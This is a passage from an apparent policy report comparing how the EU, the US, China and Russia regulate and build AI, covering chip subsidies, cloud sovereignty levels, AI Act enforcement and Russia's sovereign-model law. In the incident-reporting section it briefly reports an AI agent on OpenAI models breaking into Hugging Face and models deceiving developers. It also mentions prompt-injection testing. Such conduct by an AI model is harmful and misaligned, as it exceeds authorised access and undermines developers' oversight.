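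The first act also had successes. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) lists a shared platform for chip designers, competence centres, and five pilot lines where companies and researchers can test new production methods. The Commission says the act mobilised more than €52 billion. Some of the subsidies went to chips that Europe already makes well. Austria, for example, granted Infineon €319 million for a plant in Villach that makes chips from gallium nitride, a material suited to handling electrical power, according to news.at's *Österreich könnte von geplantem "Chips Act 2.0" stärker profitieren*.

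The Austrian official Wiesmüller, quoted by news.at, says that the 20 per cent target was unrealistic from the start and that the new bill drops it. The bill puts more weight on demand, for example through joint public purchases of chips for data centres. This responds to a weakness in the old approach, since a subsidised factory still needs customers and few European companies design the advanced AI chips that it could make. The Commission also wants faster permits, because approval of an advanced chip factory takes on average 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing places, as Computer Weekly's *EU unveils full-stack sovereignty package to build Euro tech muscle* reports.

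Governments and regions disagree about which chips to favour. The Commission would give the highest priority to the most advanced ones, including those for AI. The Freedom Party wants equal treatment for the power chips that Infineon makes for cars, trains and electricity grids. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, also warns against concentrating on chips below 5 nanometres. Both are defending industries in their own regions, but they have a point about leverage. Foreign buyers may need Europe's power chips and lithography machines, while a European latecomer to AI processors would for years offer little that they could not buy elsewhere. But AI models cannot be trained on power chips, and a cut-off of AI chips would leave the EU without a substitute.

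The bill has no budget of its own. The Commission wants to pay for it from 2028 through a new competitiveness fund that would also finance defence research. In its opinion, covered by OTS's *Regionen fordern Zwölf-Monats-Frist und eigenes Halbleiterbudget für Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the Committee of the Regions asks for a separate chip budget within that fund and for new money not taken from research or regional aid.

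### Data centres and gigafactories

The Commission's proposal for the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which would require growth of 17 to 25 per cent a year. Member states would have to designate acceleration zones, where developers would get permits faster and have a single contact point for questions. The Commission could give priority to projects it considers strategic.

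More computing capacity would not by itself make the EU more independent. Three American companies hold more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and the share of EU providers fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there. If the American companies build most of the new data centres, Europe will have more computing capacity on its territory, but the same companies will own most of it.

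AI gigafactories are meant to change this for the training of large models. The Commission has described each as a site with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as its largest existing "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. On 30 July 2026 it opened a formal call for gigafactories, which it hopes will raise €20 billion from the EU, member states and private investors. Europeans could then decide who uses the machines, but the chips would almost certainly still come from American designers, because the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres.

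### Four levels of sovereignty for public buyers

Sellers can now call a cloud service sovereign on very different grounds. CADA would replace such claims in public purchasing with four "Union assurance levels". Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) summarises the requirements, each level adding to the one before:

- Level 1: the provider has an establishment in the EU, keeps customers' data there, meets basic cybersecurity rules and discloses its subcontractors.
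- Level 2: an independent auditor checks the service, the infrastructure and staff are in the EU, and there are safeguards against access or influence from outside. Foreign AI developers may not train on data the service generates.
- Level 3: no foreign state or company controls the provider, and the staff involved are generally EU citizens.
- Level 4: sensitive data never leaves the EU, and the provider has effective control over critical software and its supply chain.

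Providers would assess themselves for level 1 and would need a positive audit, renewed each year, for the other levels. A national authority would have to recognise the service at every level.

The American-owned data centre near Frankfurt described earlier could reach level 1. Level 2 would be harder, since the owner would have to convince an auditor that it could protect customers against US demands for data. Level 3 would be out of reach unless the Commission recognised the United States as a trusted country, an exception that level 4 does not allow. According to a summary on the legal site LexBlog, the conditions for recognition include a Commission decision that the country protects personal data adequately, a market open to EU cloud providers, and no power to make providers degrade or interrupt their services. The United States would probably fail the last condition, because its sanctions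 law allows the government to forbid companies to serve a customer.

The first three levels cover where the data centre is, who owns it and whose law applies to it. They barely cover who made the chips, so a European company could qualify for level 3 with a data centre full of Nvidia processors. Level 4 goes further into the supply chain. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* interprets it as in effect requiring European hardware and software, and cites a Financial Times estimate that it covers roughly 1 per cent of public procurement. Since the EU makes no leading AI chips, under a strict reading defence ministries could not run the most demanding AI on a level 4 service.

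Member states would have a year from the law's entry into force to identify which public activities matter to public order, in fields such as defence, justice, border control, energy and health. Authorities would have to buy services at levels 2 to 4 for these activities and at level 1 for all others. The Commission could overrule a member state that chose too low a level. An authority that had to change provider would have at most 12 months, which is short for a ministry that has built its systems around one company's tools.

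Exemptions could weaken these rules considerably. An authority may buy an unrecognised service if no recognised one meets its needs, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would mean "disproportionate cost". The article on exemptions sets no threshold for that cost, so an authority reluctant to comply could interpret the term broadly. Buyers of innovative services would have to give credit to bidders who strengthen Europe's supply chain, but this credit may not decide the award. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen expects most public services to need only levels 1 and 2, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. If she is right, American companies could keep much of the public market, provided they pass the level 2 audit.

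CCIA, an industry group backed by the big cloud companies, calls the EU's plan to triple data center capacity discriminatory and unworkable, according to Fierce Network's *Sovereignty plays starring role in EU plan to triple data center capacity*. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) finds a similar divide more widely, with support from several EU stakeholders and complaints mostly from outside the EU.

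### Where the two bills stand

Neither bill is law yet. EU ministers debated Chips Act 2.0 on 24 September 2026, and the Committee of the Regions adopted its non-binding opinion on 2 December. Oliver Schenk, a German conservative, leads the European Parliament's work on the bill. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

The cloud bill's two rapporteurs, the members who draft Parliament's position, are Diego Solier, a Spanish conservative, and Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch Green. They presented a joint draft report on 11 November, which Parliament's committees were due to discuss on 1 December. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) notes that the draft does not yet represent Parliament's position.

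The two rapporteurs would tighten the Commission's plan. They worry about "label shopping", in which a company settles wherever the authority is most lenient, because the Commission's text lets only the country of a provider's main establishment enforce the rules against it. They want accredited auditors and common standards. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, a central list would also largely replace each country's own choice of levels, and private operators in critical sectors would have to assess their services too. An electricity company might then need a sovereign cloud for the systems that balance the grid, but not for its payroll.

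### Russia

Two companies make most of Russia's AI models. Yandex, the country's main search company, has YandexGPT and the newer Alice AI, and the state-controlled bank Sber has GigaChat and the image generator Kandinsky. Albert Bikbov, a columnist for the news agency Tatar-inform, is willing to call GigaChat's software sovereign because Sber built it from scratch. But he says large Russian models run on foreign servers and on American chips imported through third countries without the maker's consent.

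Russia's new AI law, signed in July 2026, reserves the term "sovereign" for fully domestic models housed in Russian data centres, and allows "national" models to include open foreign components. Developers of either kind may get state support and access to government data for training. As Bikbov describes them, these definitions cover only the model and where it runs, so Russia could call a model sovereign even if it ran entirely on Nvidia processors.

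Russia is far from closing that gap. Its chip factories work at 65 nanometres at best, a level leading manufacturers reached in the mid-2000s. In 2025 a Russian centre completed the country's first domestic lithography machine, which makes 350-nanometre circuits. If Russia were cut off from foreign chips, GigaChat would keep running on the processors already installed, but over time Sber and Yandex would struggle to train larger models or replace broken machines. The Russian state may accept this for some years, because it mainly wants services in Russian that no foreign company can switch off.

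### What independence costs

One economic argument against building chips at home is that a factory costs almost as much to run half empty as full. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory has fixed costs of $2 billion a year and can make a million chips a year. Its fixed costs are $2,000 per chip at full capacity and $4,000 at half capacity. If the United States, the EU and China all subsidise factories for the same customers, some of those factories will run half empty, and taxpayers or buyers will cover the difference.

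Production costs are also higher in Europe. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE, which the Freedom Party cites, estimates that making chips there costs 15 to 30 per cent more than at the cheapest sites in Asia. This matters a great deal for ordinary chips with thin margins, but less for AI chips, because Nvidia has kept about three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit. If production costs are a quarter of the price, a 30 per cent increase in those costs adds about 7.5 per cent to the price. High energy prices are therefore a weaker argument against a European AI chip than the lack of a competitive design and of customers.

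Critics think the rules for cloud services could themselves do harm. A Euronews commentary (2026) argues that Europe cannot triple its data-centre market so fast without "intrusive market engineering", which it says CADA provides. Limiting who may bid could leave ministries with more expensive or weaker services. The rapporteurs reply that European providers are too small because they lack large customers. Van Lanschot says in Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento* that these companies want customers rather than subsidies. Public contracts could lower the providers' costs if the providers grow enough to compete, but a protected market can also keep weak firms in business.

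Supporters regard the extra cost as insurance. Suppose a ministry spends €100 million a year on cloud services and a sovereign service would cost 20 per cent more. If losing its service would cost the ministry €1 billion, the extra €20 million is worth paying only if the chance of a cut-off exceeds 2 per cent a year. Nobody can measure that chance well. Van Lanschot points to a court as the first victim and asks whether a ministry or a hospital will be next. He seems to mean the International Criminal Court, whose chief prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denies it stopped serving the court. Even so, the case shows the chance is above zero, at least for institutions in open conflict with Washington.

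Domestic capacity also gives better protection in some layers than in others. A provider can close a cloud account overnight, so a second provider under European control protects against a sudden stop. A ban on chip sales works slowly, because the chips already in European data centres would keep running, giving Europe time to look for other suppliers. A government that has limited money and fears sudden coercion would therefore get more protection from a working reserve of cloud services than from a chip factory, which takes years to build and still needs imported designs.

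Independence does not always cost more. In *Searching for European Alternatives*, Sarkar (2026) lists 22 decisions by European public bodies to move away from dominant software products. Before 2020 they mostly cited cost or dependence on one seller, and after 2020 most cited sovereignty. The northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein gave both kinds of reason in 2024, when it announced a move to open-source office software and cloud services. Sarkar also studied more than 700 comments on the technology forum Hacker News and found people willing to accept weaker products if they were European. He chose the government cases for their variety, and the commenters were mostly software developers and business owners, so the study doesn't show how many Europeans would accept a worse service at work.

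Countries can avoid some duplication by sharing. CADA would set up a EuroCloud Federation through which public bodies in the EU could lend each other idle data-centre and cloud capacity. A hospital authority in one country might then use spare machines in another instead of buying its own. Participation would be voluntary, and a ministry may be reluctant to lend machines it wants to keep in reserve for emergencies.

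## How the four powers regulate AI

A government that cannot build a frontier model can still set the terms on which others offer one in its territory. Regulating costs far less than building a chip factory, but it works only on companies that want access to the market. The EU has a general AI law that applies to both foreign and domestic companies. The United States combines state laws with voluntary federal commitments. China requires official clearance before a company opens a generative AI service to the public, and Russia reserves certain uses and benefits for domestic models.

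| | European Union | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main instruments | AI Act (2024) | state laws, executive orders, a voluntary accord | rules on generative AI (2023), labelling (2025) and human-like services (2026) | Law No. 243-FZ (2026) |
| What triggers the strictest duties | training with more than 10²⁵ operations | training with more than 10²⁶ operations (California) | offering the public a service that can sway opinion | applying for "sovereign" or "national" status |
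| Clearance before release | no | no | yes | only for the status |
| Largest penalty for model developers | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation (California) | suspension, and fines under other laws | none set yet |

### The European Union

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do. It bans a few, including social scoring and systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring loan applications, are legal, but the system's maker has to manage its risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee it. Makers of chatbots and image generators mainly have to disclose what is artificial, and makers of spam filters have no new duties.

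The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, because the same model may be used in both a spam filter and a hiring tool. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations) and it can generate language, images or video. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models may be exempt from documenting them.

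Regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", and the European Commission can add smaller models to this class. Providers of these models, including open-source ones, must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

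Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and companies that have not signed must explain how else they will comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

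These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion risks up to €1.5 billion.

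The EU's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

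The EU's capacity to enforce the AI Act is doubtful. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them, and the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But several civil society groups point out in an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that ability, the EU would learn of violations mainly from the companies that committed them.

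The EU has also postponed part of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also banned AI that generates non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) therefore calls it misleading to say that the EU delayed the AI Act. Employers and makers of hiring software gained time, but the duties for general-purpose models still apply from their original dates, and the law firm Orrick notes in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that the Omnibus expands the AI Office's enforcement role.

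### The United States

Congress has not passed a general AI law, but it has legislated on particular harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. For frontier models, the federal government relies on cooperation with the companies.

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order that focuses mainly on cybersecurity (White House, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). It asks developers for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Three months later the framework for these reviews was still confidential, and advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition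 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot know what officials test for or whether a bad result would delay a release.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for advanced AI). The companies promised four layers of control. Each will monitor its models during training and use, above all for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check these controls, an external auditor will assess them, and a board committee will receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

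The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

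A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has long treated a company's broken public promises about privacy as deception. It could try to treat a broken promise of an external audit the same way, though nobody has tested this. The signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

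Binding duties for frontier developers come from the states. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and, before releasing each new model, a report on it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois instead regulates how people use AI. Employers there may not use AI that discriminates and must tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring, and AI systems may not provide therapy.

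### The fight over state laws

The Trump administration wants federal law to override (pre-empt) many of these state laws. In March 2026 it asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while letting them enforce general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, criticized the "patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

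The industry's case for pre-emption is based on cost and consistency. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that some state rules contradict each other, citing laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. CCIA's chief economist estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is of little use for judging safety laws that cover only a handful of developers.

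Opponents reply that Congress would remove rules without replacing them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. He objects in particular to freezing state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

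The administration has had little success in Congress so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and made those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. The FTC then proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. Butler objects, in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), that neither a president nor the FTC can cancel a state's law. He is right about the president, since an executive order does not by itself displace a state statute, but pressure may work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against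 it.

In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress. It would stop states from imposing new rules on frontier AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a state could not keep a 30-day one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto the bill.

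### China

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or companies' internal tools. They apply regardless of how much computation was used to train the model. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Companies apply through the CAC's provincial offices, and regulators publish the names of services that have cleared the process. The list had 346 services by the end of March 2025. The procedure is simpler for companies that build on a listed model.

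The assessment deals largely with speech. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent discrimination, violations of privacy or copyright, and output that incites subversion or harms national unity. A technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, called for a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 per cent of sampled answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. It could refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions, so a provider could not pass by making its chatbot decline everything about China.

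Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Most content needs a visible or audible label, and files need a hidden one in their metadata that identifies the provider. Users may ask for a copy without the visible label if they take responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

In July 2026 China added rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users. The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. It would also have barred providers from letting elderly users talk to imitations of their relatives. California has a milder law on companion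 chatbots, which requires a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors.

Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market because of what it might tell people, but their binding rules contain little about the risk that a model could escape control or help someone build a weapon. A government framework from September 2025 discusses both dangers, but companies do not have to follow it. American federal policy has a similar gap because its tests for these dangers are also voluntary.

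### Russia

The AI law that Vladimir Putin signed in July 2026 applies to large foundation models that have at least a billion parameters, can perform many tasks and can serve as a basis for other software. The parameter threshold is low, since the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion. In *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026), the lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko count Russia's YandexGPT and GigaChat, America's ChatGPT and Gemini, and China's DeepSeek among the models it covers.

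Providers of most of these models have few duties under Russia's first AI law. They must tell users who owns the generated content and on what terms they may use it, and they must make it possible to add an AI warning to audio, images and video. Sites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people label such content, but users decide whether to do so. Russia has not yet set penalties, according to SEAMLESS Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

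The heavier duties apply to developers seeking the "sovereign" status, for fully domestic models, or the "national" status, which allows open foreign components. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists the conditions. The Russian state or Russian citizens without another nationality must control the developer, and a Russian entity must own the data centres. The developer of a sovereign model must also be able to reproduce the whole process of building it, including training. Under draft rules, the developer of a national model would have to control its main characteristics and be free to retrain it. A Russian company could probably meet the conditions for national status by adapting an open-weight Chinese model.

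Both kinds of model must also conform to Russian law and to "traditional spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists these values, which include patriotism, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Vedomosti's *Испытательные лаборатории проверят духовность и нравственность ИИ* (2026) reports that officials and companies plan to turn them into test questions. The tests would include prompt injections, instructions hidden in the input to get round a model's restrictions. CNews's *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes a draft procedure in which the Institute for System Programming, a state research institute, would run the tests, the digital ministry would then seek the security agencies' agreement, and a government commission would make the final decision.

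Further draft rules that the ministry published on 27 November would require clusters of at least 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second) for a national model and 4 exaflops for a sovereign one, according to Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей*. If officials count in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 4 exaflops is roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. In practice, a developer would need imported chips to have its model recognised as sovereign. The paperwork would cost little by comparison. The ministry expects developers to spend 498 million roubles on it in total over six years, or about 334,000 roubles each if all 1,490 that it says could be affected applied.

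In return, developers may get state support, government data and a protected market. The government may reserve certain uses for models with this status, probably starting with state information systems. Foreign models already in such a system on 1 March 2027 may stay until September 2032 if their data remain in Russia. Foreign models are otherwise legal, though Russian law on personal data makes them risky for companies that upload customer information.

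The ministry's first draft went further and would have required all models deployed in Russia to respect traditional values, as Meduza's *Минцифры опубликовало законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reported in March. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, quoted in Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), says the final version is meant to give Russian AI "its own color". Bikbov, the Tatar-inform columnist, supports that aim but thinks a certified model will probably avoid political risk, which may worsen its answers to complex scientific and analytical questions.

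### One model, four markets

Suppose an American company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and earns more than $500 million a year. It has signed the accord and the EU's code of practice, and it wants to sell, in all four markets, a popular chatbot that also makes images. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China or Russia, and export controls and sanctions would also be obstacles, so the Chinese and Russian parts of this example describe the law rather than what companies do.

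| | Before release | In the product | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | give federal officials early access (voluntary); publish a safety framework and a model report (California) | put hidden marks in images and offer a tool to detect them (California) | report critical incidents within 15 days or 24 hours (California) and, from 2027, within 72 hours (New York) |
| European Union | notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations; test for systemic risks; file a model report; summarise the training data | tell users they are talking to AI; label deepfakes; add machine-readable marks | report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code; answer the Commission's requests |
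| China | pass the security assessment and file the algorithm | block forbidden content; add visible and hidden labels | explain training data and algorithms to inspectors; report serious cyber incidents within hours |
| Russia | nothing for ordinary uses; foreign owners cannot obtain the special status | let users add an AI warning; tell them who owns the output | collect Russians' personal data first in a database in Russia |

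The company first faces conflicting rules on content. Its chatbot is not allowed to answer candidly when a user in Shanghai asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. However, an executive order of July 2025 requires the same chatbot to be truthful and free of ideological bias if an American agency buys it. A filter for Chinese users could resolve much of this conflict. But the Chinese assessment also covers training data, and under the 2024 document providers were to reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material was illegal or harmful. A company that trains one model on the worldwide web would find it hard to comply without training another.

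The powers also differ on copyright. The EU wants providers to respect copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining, wherever the training takes place. The White House thinks that training on copyrighted works is legal in the United States but leaves the question to the courts. Russia lets developers of sovereign and national models train on freely accessible works without permission. Developers can't easily remove a book from a finished model, so they have to decide before training whether they want access to the European market.

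Government access to models is more sensitive. American officials may see the model a month before anyone else, the EU can demand access to evaluate it, and Chinese inspectors may ask how its algorithms work. Russia's draft rules would let the testing institute send unlimited queries on any subject to any model that seeks the special status. If the model can find flaws in software, the institute could use it as a cyber weapon. The American company does not face this demand because it cannot apply for the status, but the rule shows why governments that want each other to test for dangerous capabilities may refuse to let each other do the testing.

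The EU's and the United States' duties overlap most. The accord and the AI Act both call for tests of cyber, biological and chemical dangers, so the company could use much of the same evidence for its external auditor, its California report and its Brussels file. The EU would expect extra work on manipulation and fundamental rights. Work on China's test bank would help with almost none of this, though the company could reuse some of the parts on discrimination and privacy.

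Rules for reporting incidents also overlap, but they define incidents differently. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's definition of a critical incident generally requires death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in in California would depend mostly on this exception. The EU's code asks for a report within five days of a serious cyberattack, but the AI Act covers models on the EU market, so it is less clear how it applies to an incident with an unreleased model. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

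Labelling rules are the easiest to satisfy together. One system of hidden marks could probably meet both California's and the EU's requirements. China prescribes its own metadata and a visible label, which a company could add for Chinese users without changing the model. A common technical format for such marks would be a modest agreement that required none of the four governments to give up control over content.

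### American pressure on the EU's digital rules

The United States and the EU overlap in how they approach testing but still dispute the EU's right to regulate American companies at all. The dispute began with laws other than the AI Act, mainly the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes on American firms. That spring his administration wrote to the Commission to object to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI.

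American officials then tied the EU's digital rules to trade. In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the EU could get lower steel and aluminium tariffs if it changed them. In December, after the Commission fined Musk's platform X €120 million, the US trade representative's office named European companies that could face restrictions in return, among them SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. The State Department barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the United States. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google in July 2026, Trump said that the EU was "robbing" American companies and would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports.

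Washington regards these fines as a tax on successful American firms. EU officials reply that the laws apply to every company in their market and that trade talks cannot decide how Europe legislates. Each side has some evidence. The biggest fines have hit American companies, but American companies also dominate the markets in question, so a neutral law would produce much the same pattern. The AI Act also applies to European companies such as Mistral.

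American pressure was probably not the main cause of the Digital Omnibus, although the Commission proposed it in the same month as Lutnick's offer. European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had publicly asked for a delay in July 2025, and the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late. The Omnibus also left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have postponed those duties.

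Pressure may still affect enforcement, where the Commission can be lenient without changing a law. Trump's threat over Google did not stop the AI Office from sending its first information requests about a month later, but such requests are a small step. A large fine for an American AI developer, or an order to withdraw its model, would show much more about what Brussels is willing to risk. The dispute could also reach AI through the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with its Grok tool.

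### Do the EU's rules spread?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence on regulation elsewhere the Brussels effect. It can happen when companies find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere, or when other governments copy those rules. Bradford expects companies to follow EU rules everywhere when the EU's market is large, its regulators are capable, its rules are strict, the regulated business cannot easily move away, and making regional versions of the product is costly.

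AI meets some of these conditions. Europe is too large a market for most developers to abandon, and users in Europe cannot easily move to escape its rules. The AI Office's staffing makes it doubtful that the EU meets the condition of having capable regulators. Whether a company can offer a separate version in Europe depends on the rule. Developers choose training data and test a model's safety once for all markets, so EU rules on these steps could shape what Americans and Brazilians use. Developers can easily switch on labels, notices and filters by region.

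Most leading American developers signed the EU's code, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before it existed, so their frameworks are weak evidence of European influence. In 2024, by contrast, Meta released the versions of Llama 3.2 that can read images under a licence that gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU. When a developer leaves the EU market, the rules no longer apply to it, and Europeans lose the product.

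South Korea offers the best evidence among governments that the EU's approach is spreading. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, places duties on "high-impact" uses, requires labels on AI-generated content and obliges large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. But its largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a large company. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties. Russia's threshold of a billion parameters matches a figure in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, which treats that size as a sign of a model's generality. The match may be a coincidence, and the two laws have different purposes.

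China's rules on generative AI took effect a year before the AI Act, and its labelling duties started eleven months before the EU's, so it did not need the EU's example. In the United States, Colorado's original 2024 law was the state law closest to the European approach, with duties for the makers and users of high-risk systems. The law's replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Butler's group, quoted in Broadband Breakfast.

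## United States export controls on AI chips

The EU, China and Russia can all write rules for AI, but their developers still want chips that American firms design. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of these chips to hold back China's AI. Anyone selling an advanced AI chip to a Chinese buyer needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS has several times changed which chips need a licence and how it judges applications. In November 2026 it extended the rules to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

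### Licences, blacklists and foreign-made goods

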